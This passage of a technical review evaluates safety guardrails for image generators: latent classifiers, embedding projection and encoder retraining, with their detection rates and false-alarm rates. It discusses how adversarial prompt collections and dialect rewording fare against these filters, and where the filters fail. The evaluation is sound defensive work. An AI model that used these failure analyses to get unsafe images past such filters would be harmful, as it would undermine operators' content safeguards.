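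Contrary to the expected pattern, IGD's accuracy fell from 91.0% at step 5 to 80.8% at step 15, then climbed slowly to 90.3% at step 50. With 1,294 test prompts, the fall is too large to be explained by chance variation in the choice of prompts. One possible explanation is that IGD's labels follow the prompt, which the denoiser relies on most when the latent is still almost pure noise. Another is uneven training, since a network has only 2,800 examples to learn from, each made up of 16,384 numbers. Yang and colleagues describe the signal as stable across steps, which is hard to reconcile with a false-alarm rate that, at 95% detection, rose from 26% at step 5 to 54% at step 15.

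For IGD, combining three steps gave an accuracy of 89% to 90%, no better than step 5 alone. Combining all the steps gave 97.0%, but by then the generator has finished denoising, so stopping it saves almost no computation.

Combining steps helped CSTI more. Li and colleagues also fitted a version for each single step and set its threshold on the 200 harmless prompts, using the rule with the 7.5% ceiling. On new harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate was 15.9% for step 5, 13.5% for step 10 and 10.4% for step 15, but 4.2% for the three together. The paper rightly presents this as an advantage of the joint version, but the single-step rates should not have been so far above 7.5% if the new prompts resembled the calibration prompts. The two sets probably differed in a way that single-step versions are sensitive to, so a service with its own mix of users shouldn't rely on the ceiling.

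For CSTI, the choice of layer matters more than the choice of step. On Z-Image, the detection rate for violence was 42.4% with activations from the denoiser's first layer and 95.5% with those from layer 14. On SDXL, the rate for nudity rose from 73.6% at the earliest layer tested to 97.6% in the middle of the network. Waiting from step 5 to step 15 added about five points, too little to make up for reading the wrong layer.

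### Deciding early or deciding well

CSTI decides after step 15 of 50, so a blocked request skips the remaining 35 steps, or 70% of the denoising. Li and colleagues found that this cut running time by 61.4% to 71.7%. The reduction can fall below 70% because some work, such as encoding the prompt, takes the same time whether or not the image is finished. On SDXL it was slightly above 70%, presumably because a blocked request also skips the decoder.

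The Wukong paper gives enough detail to calculate the saving for any step. Starting up takes 0.401 seconds, each full step 0.140, and the classifier 0.124. If the check runs at step $h$, where the generator omits the last 0.023 seconds of the step, a blocked request takes

$$0.401+0.140\,(h-1)+0.117+0.124\ \text{seconds}$$

which is 1.9 seconds for $h=10$. The same timings give about 7.9 seconds for a complete picture, including 0.457 for decoding. Liu and colleagues claim a speed-up of more than five times over checking the finished image, which they say typically takes over 10 seconds. Their own component times support a factor of about four, unless the image classifier accounts for the remaining two seconds. For an accepted request, Wukong adds only the 0.124 seconds of its classifier, less than 2% of the total.

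Yang and colleagues report that FlowGuard's linear map cut the time for turning latents into pictures from 8.1 seconds to 0.2. Decoding one SDXL picture took 0.457 seconds in the Wukong measurements, so the 8.1 seconds probably covers many denoising steps. A service that checks once per picture would save much less time.

An earlier decision saves more on every request it blocks but misses more unsafe ones. CSTI's results allow a rough calculation of the exchange. Suppose that 100 unsafe requests arrive and the false-alarm rate is 5% either way:

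| | Decide at step 5 | Decide at step 15, using steps 5, 10 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests blocked | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Unsafe requests missed | 13.2 | 5.5 |
| Steps avoided on each blocked request | 45 | 35 |
| Steps avoided in total | 3,906 | 3,308 |

Waiting takes about 600 extra steps, enough to generate 12 complete pictures, and catches about eight more unsafe requests. If the check is the service's last safeguard, waiting is worthwhile, because the computation for 12 pictures matters little compared with delivering eight unsafe ones to users.

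The answer changes if the service also runs a classifier on finished images. That classifier can catch many of the unsafe pictures that the early check misses, so a miss mostly wastes computation. But no later safeguard can restore a harmless request that the early check has stopped. The operator should therefore set the early check's threshold so that it stops only the clearest cases, and leave the doubtful ones to a later check. This setting saves less computation than the figures above suggest.

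A guardrail that checks at several steps can stop obvious cases early and judge others more accurately later. FlowGuard's design allows this because it checks a few selected steps and stops as soon as one score reaches the threshold. But each check gives a harmless picture another chance to trigger a false alarm, just as each added concept does in Latent Guard. CSTI avoids this problem by collecting evidence at three steps and deciding once, but it always has to run 15 steps.

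Checking an image while it forms saves less computation when the generator takes fewer steps. With 50 steps, a check at step 15 avoids 35 runs of the denoiser, while InGuard's check on Z-Image-Turbo avoids five. If a generator made its picture in a single step, a check could not interrupt the denoising, and checking the latent could save only the final decoding.

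## Methods that change the representation instead of blocking the request

With a latent check, the user gets either a complete picture or nothing. Steering changes the representation during generation so that the user still gets a safe picture. If a service forbids dogs, a steered version of "a dog asleep under a table in a crowded library" might show the library with nothing under the table.

Steering fails when it leaves a picture unsafe or alters one that would have been harmless. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of hostile prompts that still produce an unsafe picture. This rate does not cover needless alteration, which is harder to measure because it comes in degrees. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) scores how closely each steered picture resembles the one that the unprotected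 generator makes. Most papers instead report two coarser measures on ordinary captions. The FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and a lower score is better. The CLIP score measures how similar a picture's CLIP vector is to its prompt's.

### Safe Latent Diffusion and the I2P prompts

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, adapted classifier-free guidance to push a picture away from a written description of forbidden content. Their description, $S$, lists 20 terms, including "violence", "nudity" and "drug use". At each step, the generator runs the denoiser three times on the same noisy latent: with an empty prompt, with the user's prompt $c$ and with $S$. The noise estimate becomes

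$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)-\gamma\big],\qquad \gamma=\mu\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,S)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Without $\gamma$, this is the ordinary guidance formula. The bracket in $\gamma$ isolates what the description would add to the picture, and the generator subtracts it. The factor $\mu$ sets the strength of the correction separately for each number in the latent:

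$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\big(1,\;s_S\,|\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,S)|\big) & \text{if } \epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,S)<\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The published formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the text describes a factor capped at 1, which requires a minimum.

Suppose the estimate for one number is 0.20 with the empty prompt, 0.50 with the user's prompt and 0.60 with the description. With $s=7.5$, ordinary guidance gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.30 = 2.45. With $s_S=1000$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the factor $\mu$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.40, so the correction more than cancels the prompt's effect and the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.40) = −0.55.

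Schramowski and colleagues intend the threshold $\lambda$ to select the numbers that the prompt pushes towards forbidden content, but it can also select numbers that the prompt pushes away from it. If the prompt's estimate were −0.50, for example, the prompt and the description would move the number in opposite directions from 0.20, yet the difference of −1.10 would still be below $\lambda$ and trigger a full correction.

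The method also waits for some steps before correcting the image, so that its layout can form. A momentum term then strengthens corrections that keep pointing in the same direction. The third run increases denoiser computation by about half.

To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues built I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a collection that many later guardrail papers use. They searched Lexica, a website of pictures that people had made with Stable Diffusion, for 26 keywords in seven categories of inappropriate content. They kept the prompts behind up to 250 of the top results for each keyword and removed duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts. The search ranked results by how well the picture matched the keyword, so many of the prompts contain no offensive words. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts in I2P toxic. I2P is therefore a good test of whether a guardrail works when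 the prompt's wording is inoffensive.

The researchers generated ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 at four strengths of correction. They checked the pictures with two image classifiers, Q16 for inappropriate content in general and NudeNet for nudity.

| Setting | Steps before correction starts | $\lambda$ | Inappropriate pictures on I2P | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
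| No steering | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 1.0 | 9% | 18.76 |

Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the classifiers' false-alarm rate is about the same as the 9% in the last row, so the maximum setting may have removed nearly all the inappropriate content. That setting also changes the pictures most. A simpler method, which replaces the empty prompt with the forbidden description in ordinary guidance, reached 18%. This is slightly better than the medium setting, although the paper describes the simpler method as worse.

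In a user study, about 63% of users judged the steered pictures to be as good as the originals or better. The paper describes this as a slight preference for steering, but the figure includes ties, so most users who saw a difference may have preferred the original.

### Correcting only part of the picture

Adversarial prompts are much harder for Safe Latent Diffusion to handle. *Detect-and-Guide* (2025) reports that pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from Ring-A-Bell attack prompts showed 3,279 exposed body parts without steering, 3,523 with the weak setting, 3,512 with the medium one and 1,864 with the strong one. Steering's late start may explain part of this failure, since a prompt that pushes strongly towards nudity can determine much of the picture in the first 10 or 15 steps.

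Detect-and-Guide also uses guidance, but first locates the forbidden content. It optimises the embedding of an artificial word, called a guideline token, until the token's cross-attention map marks where that content appears in the image as it forms. The generator then steers only the marked region, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to zero outside that region in the formula above. In the library example, the correction would apply to the dog under the table but not to the shelves.

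The method depends on an accurate map because it does not correct patches that the map misses. Early maps come from a latent that is mostly noise, so the developers studied how well the maps work at different noise levels and whether a single map could replace several. The maps could also serve as a latent check without any steering.

### SAFREE: removing a forbidden direction from the prompt

Guidance changes the picture at each step, whereas Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, mainly change the prompt embedding. Their method needs no training and has four main steps:

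1. The operator lists phrases for the forbidden concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The text encoder turns each into a vector, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix $C$. All their weighted sums make up the forbidden subspace.
2. For each token $i$ in the prompt, SAFREE leaves the token out and averages the vectors of the others, giving $\bar p_{\setminus i}$. It then measures how much of this average lies outside the forbidden subspace:

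$$d_i=\big\lVert (I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\big\rVert,\qquad P_C=C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

3. If leaving out a token moves the rest of the prompt away from the forbidden subspace, the token was probably pulling it closer. SAFREE flags a token if $d_i$ is more than $1+\alpha$ times the average distance for the other tokens, with $\alpha=0.01$.
4. It replaces the vector $p_i$ of each flagged token with $P_I(I-P_C)p_i$. The matrix $I-P_C$ removes the forbidden part. $P_I$ then projects the result onto the space that the averages from step 2 span, so that the new vector still fits the rest of the prompt.

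SAFREE uses the altered embedding for only some of the denoising steps and the original embedding for the rest. The number of steps that use the altered embedding is $10\,\sigma(1-\cos)$, rounded, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the original and projected embeddings. Since the cosine lies between −1 and 1, this is always between 5 and 9 steps. SAFREE also weakens features of the forming image that are linked to the flagged words.

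Yoon and colleagues report that SAFREE produces 22% less unsafe content than other training-free methods across five prompt collections. Because the operator supplies the phrases that describe what to remove, SAFREE can also remove content that only one service prohibits, such as an artist's style.

### The projection in two dimensions

Suppose, for example, that the projection acts on two-number vectors, where the first number measures how strongly a word suggests dogs and the second covers everything else. The forbidden subspace is then the first axis, and removing the forbidden part means setting the first number to zero. $P_I$ changes nothing here, because the averages already span the whole plane.

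In this example, the prompt is "a spaniel on a leash in the park at sunset". The small words are ignored, and each of the other four has an invented vector of length 1. Leaving out "spaniel" gives a distance of (0.80 + 0.96 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.92. The other three distances average 0.813, so the ratio for "spaniel" is 0.92 / 0.813 = 1.13, which is above the threshold of 1.05 for $\alpha=0.05$.

| Word | Vector | Distance without the word | Ratio | Vector after a hard threshold |
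|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaniel | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.920 | 1.13 | (0, 0.60) |
| leash | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.853 | 1.02 | (0.60, 0.80) |
| park | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.800 | 0.94 | (0.28, 0.96) |
| sunset | (0, 1.00) | 0.787 | 0.92 | (0, 1.00) |

Only "spaniel" loses its dog component. "Leash" falls just below the threshold and keeps its entire dog component, so the generator might still draw a dog on the leash. With SAFREE's setting of 0.01, "leash" would be above the threshold and lose that whole component.

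The test is also indirect, because the distances depend only on the second numbers. If the vector for "spaniel" were (3, 1), its second number would match that of "sunset", and the test would miss it despite its large dog component. The test works here because all the vectors have the same length, so a word with more of "dog" has less of everything else.

### SAGE: a gradual threshold

SAGE, the component of *InGuard* that corrects risky prompts, replaces the hard threshold with a gradual one. Each word gets a weight $g_i$ between 0 and 1, and its new vector is a mixture of the original vector $p_i$ and the projected one, $\hat p_i$:

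$$g_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i-(1+\alpha)}{\tau}\right),\qquad \tilde p_i=(1-g_i)\,p_i+g_i\,\hat p_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the ratio from the example. The temperature $\tau$ sets how gradually the weight changes, and it has one value above the threshold and another below. At the threshold, $g_i$ is 0.5.

With invented temperatures of 0.02 above the threshold and 0.05 below it, the four words change as follows.

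| Word | Weight $g_i$ | Vector after SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| spaniel | 0.98 | (0.01, 0.60) |
| leash | 0.36 | (0.38, 0.80) |
| park | 0.10 | (0.25, 0.96) |
| sunset | 0.07 | (0, 1.00) |

"Leash" now loses about a third of its dog component, but "park", which needed no correction, also loses a little. The gradual rule replaces a few large errors with many small ones. A higher temperature below the threshold strengthens both effects.

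Unlike SAFREE, SAGE runs only on prompts that InGuard's classifier has flagged, removes only the concepts that match the flagged categories, and uses the altered embedding at every denoising step. The full concept list has 34 entries in English and Chinese: 13 for pornography, 11 for gore and two for each of the five controlled characters. SAGE also applies the two projections in the opposite order from SAFREE, $\hat p_i=(I-P_C)P_I\,p_i$. Removing the forbidden part last guarantees that none is left in $\hat p_i$, whereas SAFREE's second projection can bring some of it back.

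To find the risky words, SAGE replaces each word token in turn and encodes the whole prompt again each time. A prompt with 100 word tokens therefore needs 100 extra passes through a text encoder that may have billions of parameters.

Alibaba's researchers compared SAGE with SAFREE on the prompts that InGuard's classifier had flagged. They measured success as the share of originally unsafe pictures that became safe. To measure disturbance, they took the flagged prompts that were harmless and had produced a safe picture, and calculated the share whose new picture no longer matched the prompt.

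| Generator | SAFREE, success | SAGE, success | SAFREE, disturbance | SAGE, disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2% | 67.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7% | 55.9% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 58.2% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| InternVL-U | 29.2% | 54.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

SAGE did better on both measures on every generator, but the experiment changed several things at once, so how much the gradual threshold contributed is unclear. The researchers also set SAGE's $\alpha$ separately for each generator and category, with values from −0.05 to 0.06. Success is judged only on safety, so a picture that lost the user's subject along with the forbidden content still counts as a success.

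Even with SAGE, 32% to 70% of the unsafe pictures stayed unsafe. An operator could not rely on either method alone and would still need InGuard's later check on the image latent.

### DES: retraining the text encoder

SAFREE and SAGE correct each prompt as it arrives. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) instead retrains the text encoder so that it no longer produces unsafe embeddings. The method, DES (Distorting Embedding Space), uses 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from the sexual category of CoPro, the dataset built for Latent Guard.

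For each unsafe vector $u_i$, DES finds the safe vector $s_i^{*}$ in the training set that is least similar to it. It then subtracts a multiple of the vector $n$ for "nudity" to get a target:

$$t_i=s_i^{*}-\beta\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}$$

The subtraction is necessary because even the least similar safe vectors tended to have a positive cosine similarity with "nudity". Training then combines three losses. One moves the encoder's output for each unsafe prompt towards its target, another keeps the output for safe prompts close to the original, and the last moves "nudity" towards the vector of an empty prompt. A prompt for a pornographic picture might therefore produce a painting of a fox, as in one published example. Training took about 90 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the new encoder is as fast as the old one.

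The table gives attack success rates on four collections of adversarial prompts, with NudeNet judging the pictures.

| Generator and method | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, no steering | 45.16% | 73.93% | 98.13% | 94.93% | 78.04% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 27.42% | 59.20% | 97.20% | 62.50% | 61.58% |
| SAFREE | 10.48% | 41.20% | 76.64% | 48.90% | 44.31% |
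| DES | 0.00% | 0.40% | 0.93% | 0.74% | 0.52% |
| FLUX.1, no steering | 37.10% | 36.40% | 88.79% | 63.24% | 56.38% |
| DES on FLUX.1 | 8.06% | 6.60% | 11.21% | 9.56% | 8.86% |

The abstract reports an attack success rate of 9.47% for FLUX.1, slightly above the average of the four results. FLUX.1 has several text encoders, and Ahn and Jung retrained each one separately. None of the attack prompts was in the training data, so the low rates are good evidence that the retraining also works on prompts it did not use. Attackers with full access to the model succeeded more often, up to 18.31% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

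Ahn and Jung also report that harmless pictures stay almost as good as before. The FID improved from 16.57 to 15.44, and the CLIP score fell only from 26.46 to 25.52. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with TIFA, a more detailed measure. TIFA splits each prompt into questions about details such as objects, colours and counts, and a model that reads images answers them from the picture. With DES on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the overall score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, and the score on questions about food fell from 84.1 to 71.1.

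Yousaf and colleagues traced much of this loss to harmless prompts whose embeddings had moved closer together. They measured the spread of $B$ embeddings $z_i$ around their mean $\bar z$:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

DES reduced the spread to 80% of its original value overall, and to 68% for food. If "three golden retrievers" and "two golden retrievers" get more similar embeddings, the denoiser has less information to distinguish them. DES keeps each safe embedding close to its original position but does not preserve the distances between safe embeddings.

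Adding losses that preserve the spread and the similarities between neighbouring prompts restored most of the lost accuracy. This result supports the explanation more strongly than the correlation between spread and accuracy does.

| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average attack success rate | TIFA score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.6% | 76.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 59.8% | 73.9 |
| DES | 1.0% | 71.6 |
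| DES with the added losses | 1.2% | 75.4 |

Yousaf and colleagues also call their version SAGE, but it is unrelated to InGuard's SAGE. They had an interest in finding a weakness in DES, since their method corrects it. However, results on GenEval, a second test of whether pictures contain the right objects, colours and counts, follow the same pattern. The score was 60.8 without steering, 56.7 with DES and 59.8 with the added losses.

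### Concepts that nobody listed

Steering and latent checks both use a list of concepts or labelled examples to specify what to look for. Either one defines a limited number of directions in the representation. For instance, a list of 20 phrases spans at most 20 of the 768 dimensions of a token vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

A projection changes nothing outside the directions it removes. Suppose a service lists "dog" for removal but not "hamster", and the vector for "hamster" has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with "dog". The projection removes the part the two share and leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1-0.5^2}\approx 0.87$. This vector includes everything that distinguishes a hamster from a dog, so the generator will probably still draw a hamster.

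A latent check can do better here because a partial match can block the whole request, but this also causes more false alarms.

Listing more concepts extends the protection but also removes more from the representations of harmless words. Removing "dog", for example, also removes part of the representations of "wolf" and "hot dog". A list of 768 independent concepts would span the whole space, so the projection would reduce every flagged token to zero.

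InGuard cannot control a sixth character as built, because its classifier has no label for one and SAGE has no vectors to remove. The classifier also identifies only one controlled character per prompt, so if a prompt asks for both Elsa and Doraemon, InGuard removes at most one. Alibaba's researchers list the finite concept set among the limitations they want to address.

DES has no concept list when it runs, so its coverage depends on the training pairs. To cover more than sexual content, Ahn and Jung added 8,931 pairs about violence and illegal activity and replaced "nudity" in the last loss with "nudity, blood, politics". The attack success rate on I2P, averaged over six non-sexual categories, fell from 30.06% to 1.88%. It fell from 35.83% to 0.50% for self-harm and from 20.35% to 0.87% for hate, although none of the added pairs came from those categories.

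This is the best evidence that steering can work on concepts nobody listed, at least when they are related to listed ones. A prompt about self-harm may share much of its embedding with prompts about violence and blood. But the broader training also changed harmless pictures more, raising the FID from 15.44 to 19.10 and lowering the CLIP score from 25.52 to 24.90. Some of the extra protection may therefore come from the encoder following all prompts less closely.

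## Detection rates on prompts the checks were not built on

Most results for latent checks come from the checks' own developers, who used different prompts and accepted different false-alarm rates. Li and colleagues ran seven detectors, including their own, CSTI, on the same eight collections of unsafe prompts and set every detector's false-alarm rate to 5%.

### Seven detectors at a 5% false-alarm rate

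Six of the collections contain prompts for nudity and two contain prompts for violence. Ring-A-Bell and I2P each supply one collection of each kind. The other nudity collections are MMA-Diffusion, P4D, UnLearn and one called "Custom", which Li and colleagues don't describe. People wrote the I2P prompts, while Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D consist of computer-generated adversarial prompts.

The detectors are a public text classifier, two checks on the prompt embedding (Latent Guard and GuardT2I) and four checks that run during image generation. Detect-and-Guide is a steering method, so Li and colleagues used only the part that detects forbidden content. The table gives detection rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

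| Detector | Nudity, average of six collections | I2P, nudity | Ring-A-Bell, violence | I2P, violence | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 22.1% | 10.9% | 35.1% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| GuardT2I | 58.9% | 50.3% | 24.9% | 17.3% | 40.0% |
| Latent Guard | 43.4% | 20.2% | 54.9% | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| Detect-and-Guide | 67.6% | 87.1% | 38.9% | 23.3% | 49.3% |
| Wukong | 83.1% | 86.7% | 93.8% | 76.8% | 84.2% |
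| IGD | 94.4% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 77.3% | 90.8% |
| CSTI | 98.2% | 98.5% | 100% | 83.1% | 94.9% |

The overall average gives nudity and violence equal weight, so each violence collection counts three times as much as each nudity collection. With this weighting, Latent Guard and GuardT2I have almost the same average, even though GuardT2I did 15 points better on nudity and 16 points worse on violence.

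Latent Guard caught between 52% and 56% of the prompts in four nudity collections (Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, P4D and Custom), but only about 20% in I2P and UnLearn. It had the same gap between Ring-A-Bell and I2P on violent prompts. Many I2P prompts don't name the content that makes their pictures unsafe, so they are a good test of the claim that a latent check catches meaning regardless of wording.

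Wukong, IGD and CSTI did much better on I2P, catching 87% to 99% of the nudity prompts and 77% to 83% of the violence prompts.

### From an AUC above 0.9 to a detection rate of 40%

In its developers' tests, Latent Guard had an AUC above 0.9 on synonyms and adversarial prompts. Its detection rate at 5% false alarms could still be much lower, because that rate describes a single strict threshold, while the AUC covers every threshold, including ones that would block half of all harmless requests.

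A rough conversion is possible if the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUC of $A$ then corresponds to a detection rate of

$$D=\Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)-1.645\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The number 1.645 sets the threshold so that 5% of harmless prompts score above it. Latent Guard's AUC of 0.914 on synonyms corresponds to a detection rate of about 61%. Three collections appear both in its developers' tests and in the comparison.

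| Collection | AUC in the developers' tests | Detection rate from the formula | Detection rate in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 0.749 | 24% | 20% for nudity, 19% for violence |
| P4D | 0.881 | 51% | 56% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.955 | 77% | 52% for nudity, 55% for violence |

Latent Guard performed about as well on I2P and P4D as its developers' own results predict. Its detection rates were much lower than predicted only on Ring-A-Bell. The formula is only a guide, because real scores may not follow bell curves. For example, a version of CSTI that used only the mean of each channel had an average AUC of 0.917 and an average detection rate of 86%.

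The source of the prompts therefore explains much of the difference. Latent Guard's highest scores came from captions a language model had written around single concepts, and its AUC was already much lower on I2P. Its developers also tuned the threshold for each outside collection, whereas Li and colleagues used one threshold for all collections.

Latent Guard's detection rate may also depend on its concept list. Any listed concept can cause a false alarm, so holding the total false-alarm rate to 5% requires a strict threshold. CSTI has a separate detector for nudity, which is allowed a 5% false-alarm rate for that concept alone. Blocking violence as well would require a second detector, and the two together could stop up to 10% of harmless requests. Li and colleagues don't say which list they gave Latent Guard. It might have done better on the nudity collections with a short list of words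 for nudity.

GuardT2I's detection rate depended heavily on its false-alarm rate. In tests by Qi and colleagues, also on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it caught 89% of the P4D prompts but refused about half or more of the harmless ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 48% of the P4D prompts.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

The test was easier for CSTI than for a general check, because Li and colleagues had fitted CSTI to the two concepts they tested. The fitting used no attack prompts, so the results are good evidence that CSTI can handle unfamiliar wordings, but the test did not cover unfamiliar concepts.

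CSTI's lead over IGD is uncertain. On nudity, CSTI averaged 3.8 points higher, but only 1.6 points higher without the undescribed Custom collection, and IGD did slightly better on P4D. The two detectors may not have run on the same prompts. CSTI's UnLearn rates on all five generators are consistent with a collection of 142 prompts. IGD's rate of 96.97% is not, because catching 137 of 142 gives 96.48% and catching 138 gives 97.18%. Li and colleagues may have averaged several runs or interpolated between thresholds, but they mention neither.

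IGD may also have had an advantage on I2P, since its developers trained the original version on I2P prompts. Li and colleagues say they followed released versions of the other detectors where they could, but they don't specify which ones they retrained.

The gap between the prompt checks and the three strongest in-generation checks is better supported. Wukong and IGD come from other research teams, so Li and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour them, and both did more than twice as well overall as Latent Guard. However, a check may be able to do well without reading the forming image. SafeGuider, which was not in the comparison, reads only the prompt embedding and missed few P4D and I2P prompts in its developers' tests. They trained it on attack prompts, which Latent Guard's training data lacked, so the training data could explain much of the gap.

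Prompt style could also explain some of the I2P results. Li and colleagues don't name the source of the 300 harmless prompts used to set the thresholds. If those prompts are ordinary captions, a detector can score well on I2P partly by recognising the style of I2P's prompts.

The comparison also counts every prompt in an unsafe collection as unsafe, whatever picture it produces. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated pictures from several prompt collections and found that only 32.0% of the pictures from I2P prompts were risky, close to the 32.28% in the Wukong experiments. A check that predicted every picture perfectly would therefore have a measured detection rate of only about 32% on I2P. The share of risky pictures may be higher among the nudity prompts alone, but CSTI's rate of 98.5% probably includes many requests that would have produced acceptable pictures.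 Li and colleagues intend CSTI to stop these requests too.

Latent Guard flags 20% of the prompts in I2P, but how good that is depends on which prompts it flags. They might be mostly prompts that lead to nudity, which would be a fairly good result, or mostly harmless ones. Scoring each detector against the images the prompts produce would show which.

Li and colleagues don't explain how they ran Latent Guard on generators with other text encoders. Its scores differ even between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which use the same encoder and should give identical results. These differences are less than one percentage point, too small to affect the conclusions for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

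### The same requests in five dialects

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), who had no detector of their own in the test, checked Latent Guard on reworded prompts in *Not Safe for All*. They took 2,216 unsafe prompts from T2I-RiskyPrompt and 2,400 harmless ones based on picture captions, and used the language model GPT-5.4 to rewrite each prompt in five dialects of English. To check that the meaning had survived, they used a second model to translate the dialect versions back into standard English. A third model classified 98.46% of the results as having the same content as the originals. No native speakers checked the dialects, so the prompts may not resemble what people who speak them would write.

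Latent Guard ran with its default threshold, so its false-alarm rate varied. The last column of the table gives its estimated detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Wording | Unsafe prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Estimated detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 37.3% | 3.8% | 42% |
| African American English | 52.4% | 8.1% | 43% |
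| Chicano English | 45.2% | 2.8% | 56% |
| Singaporean English | 41.9% | 8.6% | 31% |
| Indian English | 34.6% | 1.3% | 57% |
| Jamaican English | 41.7% | 6.5% | 37% |

The 42% estimate for standard English is close to the 40.3% average in Li and colleagues' comparison, although the prompts differ and cover 14 categories of content. Two separate teams found that Latent Guard misses more than half of unsafe prompts at a false-alarm rate a service might accept.

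Latent Guard flagged more unsafe prompts when they were rewritten in four of the dialects and slightly fewer in Indian English, so rewriting in dialect was not a reliable way past the check. The increase doesn't mean that it recognised harm better. In African American English, its score rose by 1.11 on average for unsafe prompts and by 1.48 for harmless ones. The wording moved both groups closer to the forbidden concepts, and the estimated detection rate at 5% false alarms hardly changed.

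The other estimates vary more, partly because the dialect versions of the harmless prompts differ more from their originals. Many of the originals are lists of photographic terms like lenses and lighting, which the rewriting often turned into ordinary phrases. In Indian English, the unsafe prompts barely changed, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.97 to the originals, compared with 0.75 for the harmless ones. The high estimate for that dialect is therefore weak evidence of how rewording unsafe requests affects detection.

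Kim and colleagues also tested whether Latent Guard was just reacting to unfamiliar text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until the CLIP vectors had moved as far as they had with the dialects. The typos raised the false-alarm rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points and lowered the detection rate by 1.4 to 3.6 points. For African American English, typos alone would account for 3.1 points of the 4.3-point rise in false alarms, but none of the rise in detection.

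This experiment also gives some evidence on whether Latent Guard responds to the hidden meaning of adversarial prompts or only to their odd tokens, a question its own adversarial tests left open. Typing errors made it flag only a few more harmless prompts in every hundred. If the odd tokens in adversarial prompts have a similar effect, they explain little of its success on those prompts. But adversarial prompts are much stranger than a misspelt caption, so this result doesn't settle the question.

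Latent Guard's concept list may partly explain its low detection rate in standard English. Of the 2,216 unsafe prompts, 795 ask for logos, cartoon characters, political figures or political metaphors, which a list built around harms such as violence and hate might not cover. But Latent Guard caught at most 58% of the other 1,421 prompts, and that is the rate if it missed all 795.

Zhang and colleagues had rewritten the prompts to make the risky content clear, so indirect wording is not to blame here either. Their own word list for the same 14 categories reduced the share of prompts that led to a risky picture from 79% to 12%. They knew the categories when they compiled it, and they don't report how many harmless prompts it blocks. Still, an operator who knows what to forbid may do better with a carefully made word list than with Latent Guard and a general one, as long as users ask plainly.

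The dialect test also included the public text classifier from Li and colleagues' comparison. In standard English, the classifier caught 71.6% of the unsafe prompts with a false-alarm rate of 15.6%, equivalent to about 48% at 5% false alarms. That is slightly better than Latent Guard's 42%, but Latent Guard was 15 points ahead in the earlier comparison. The advantage of checking the embedding therefore depends on the prompts. It was largest on adversarial strings such as those in P4D, where Latent Guard caught 56% and the text classifier caught 12%.

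Steering was not very effective, and dialect usually made little difference. Kim and colleagues ran Safe Latent Diffusion at its strong setting on prompts that had produced unsafe pictures both with and without dialect wording. A classifier covering five kinds of content still rated between 54% and 66% of the steered pictures from the dialect prompts as unsafe. This share differed by less than four points from the share for the non-dialect wording, except in Jamaican English, where it was 12 points lower, possibly because the text encoder handles Jamaican English less well.

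### Indirect wording, other languages and unlisted concepts

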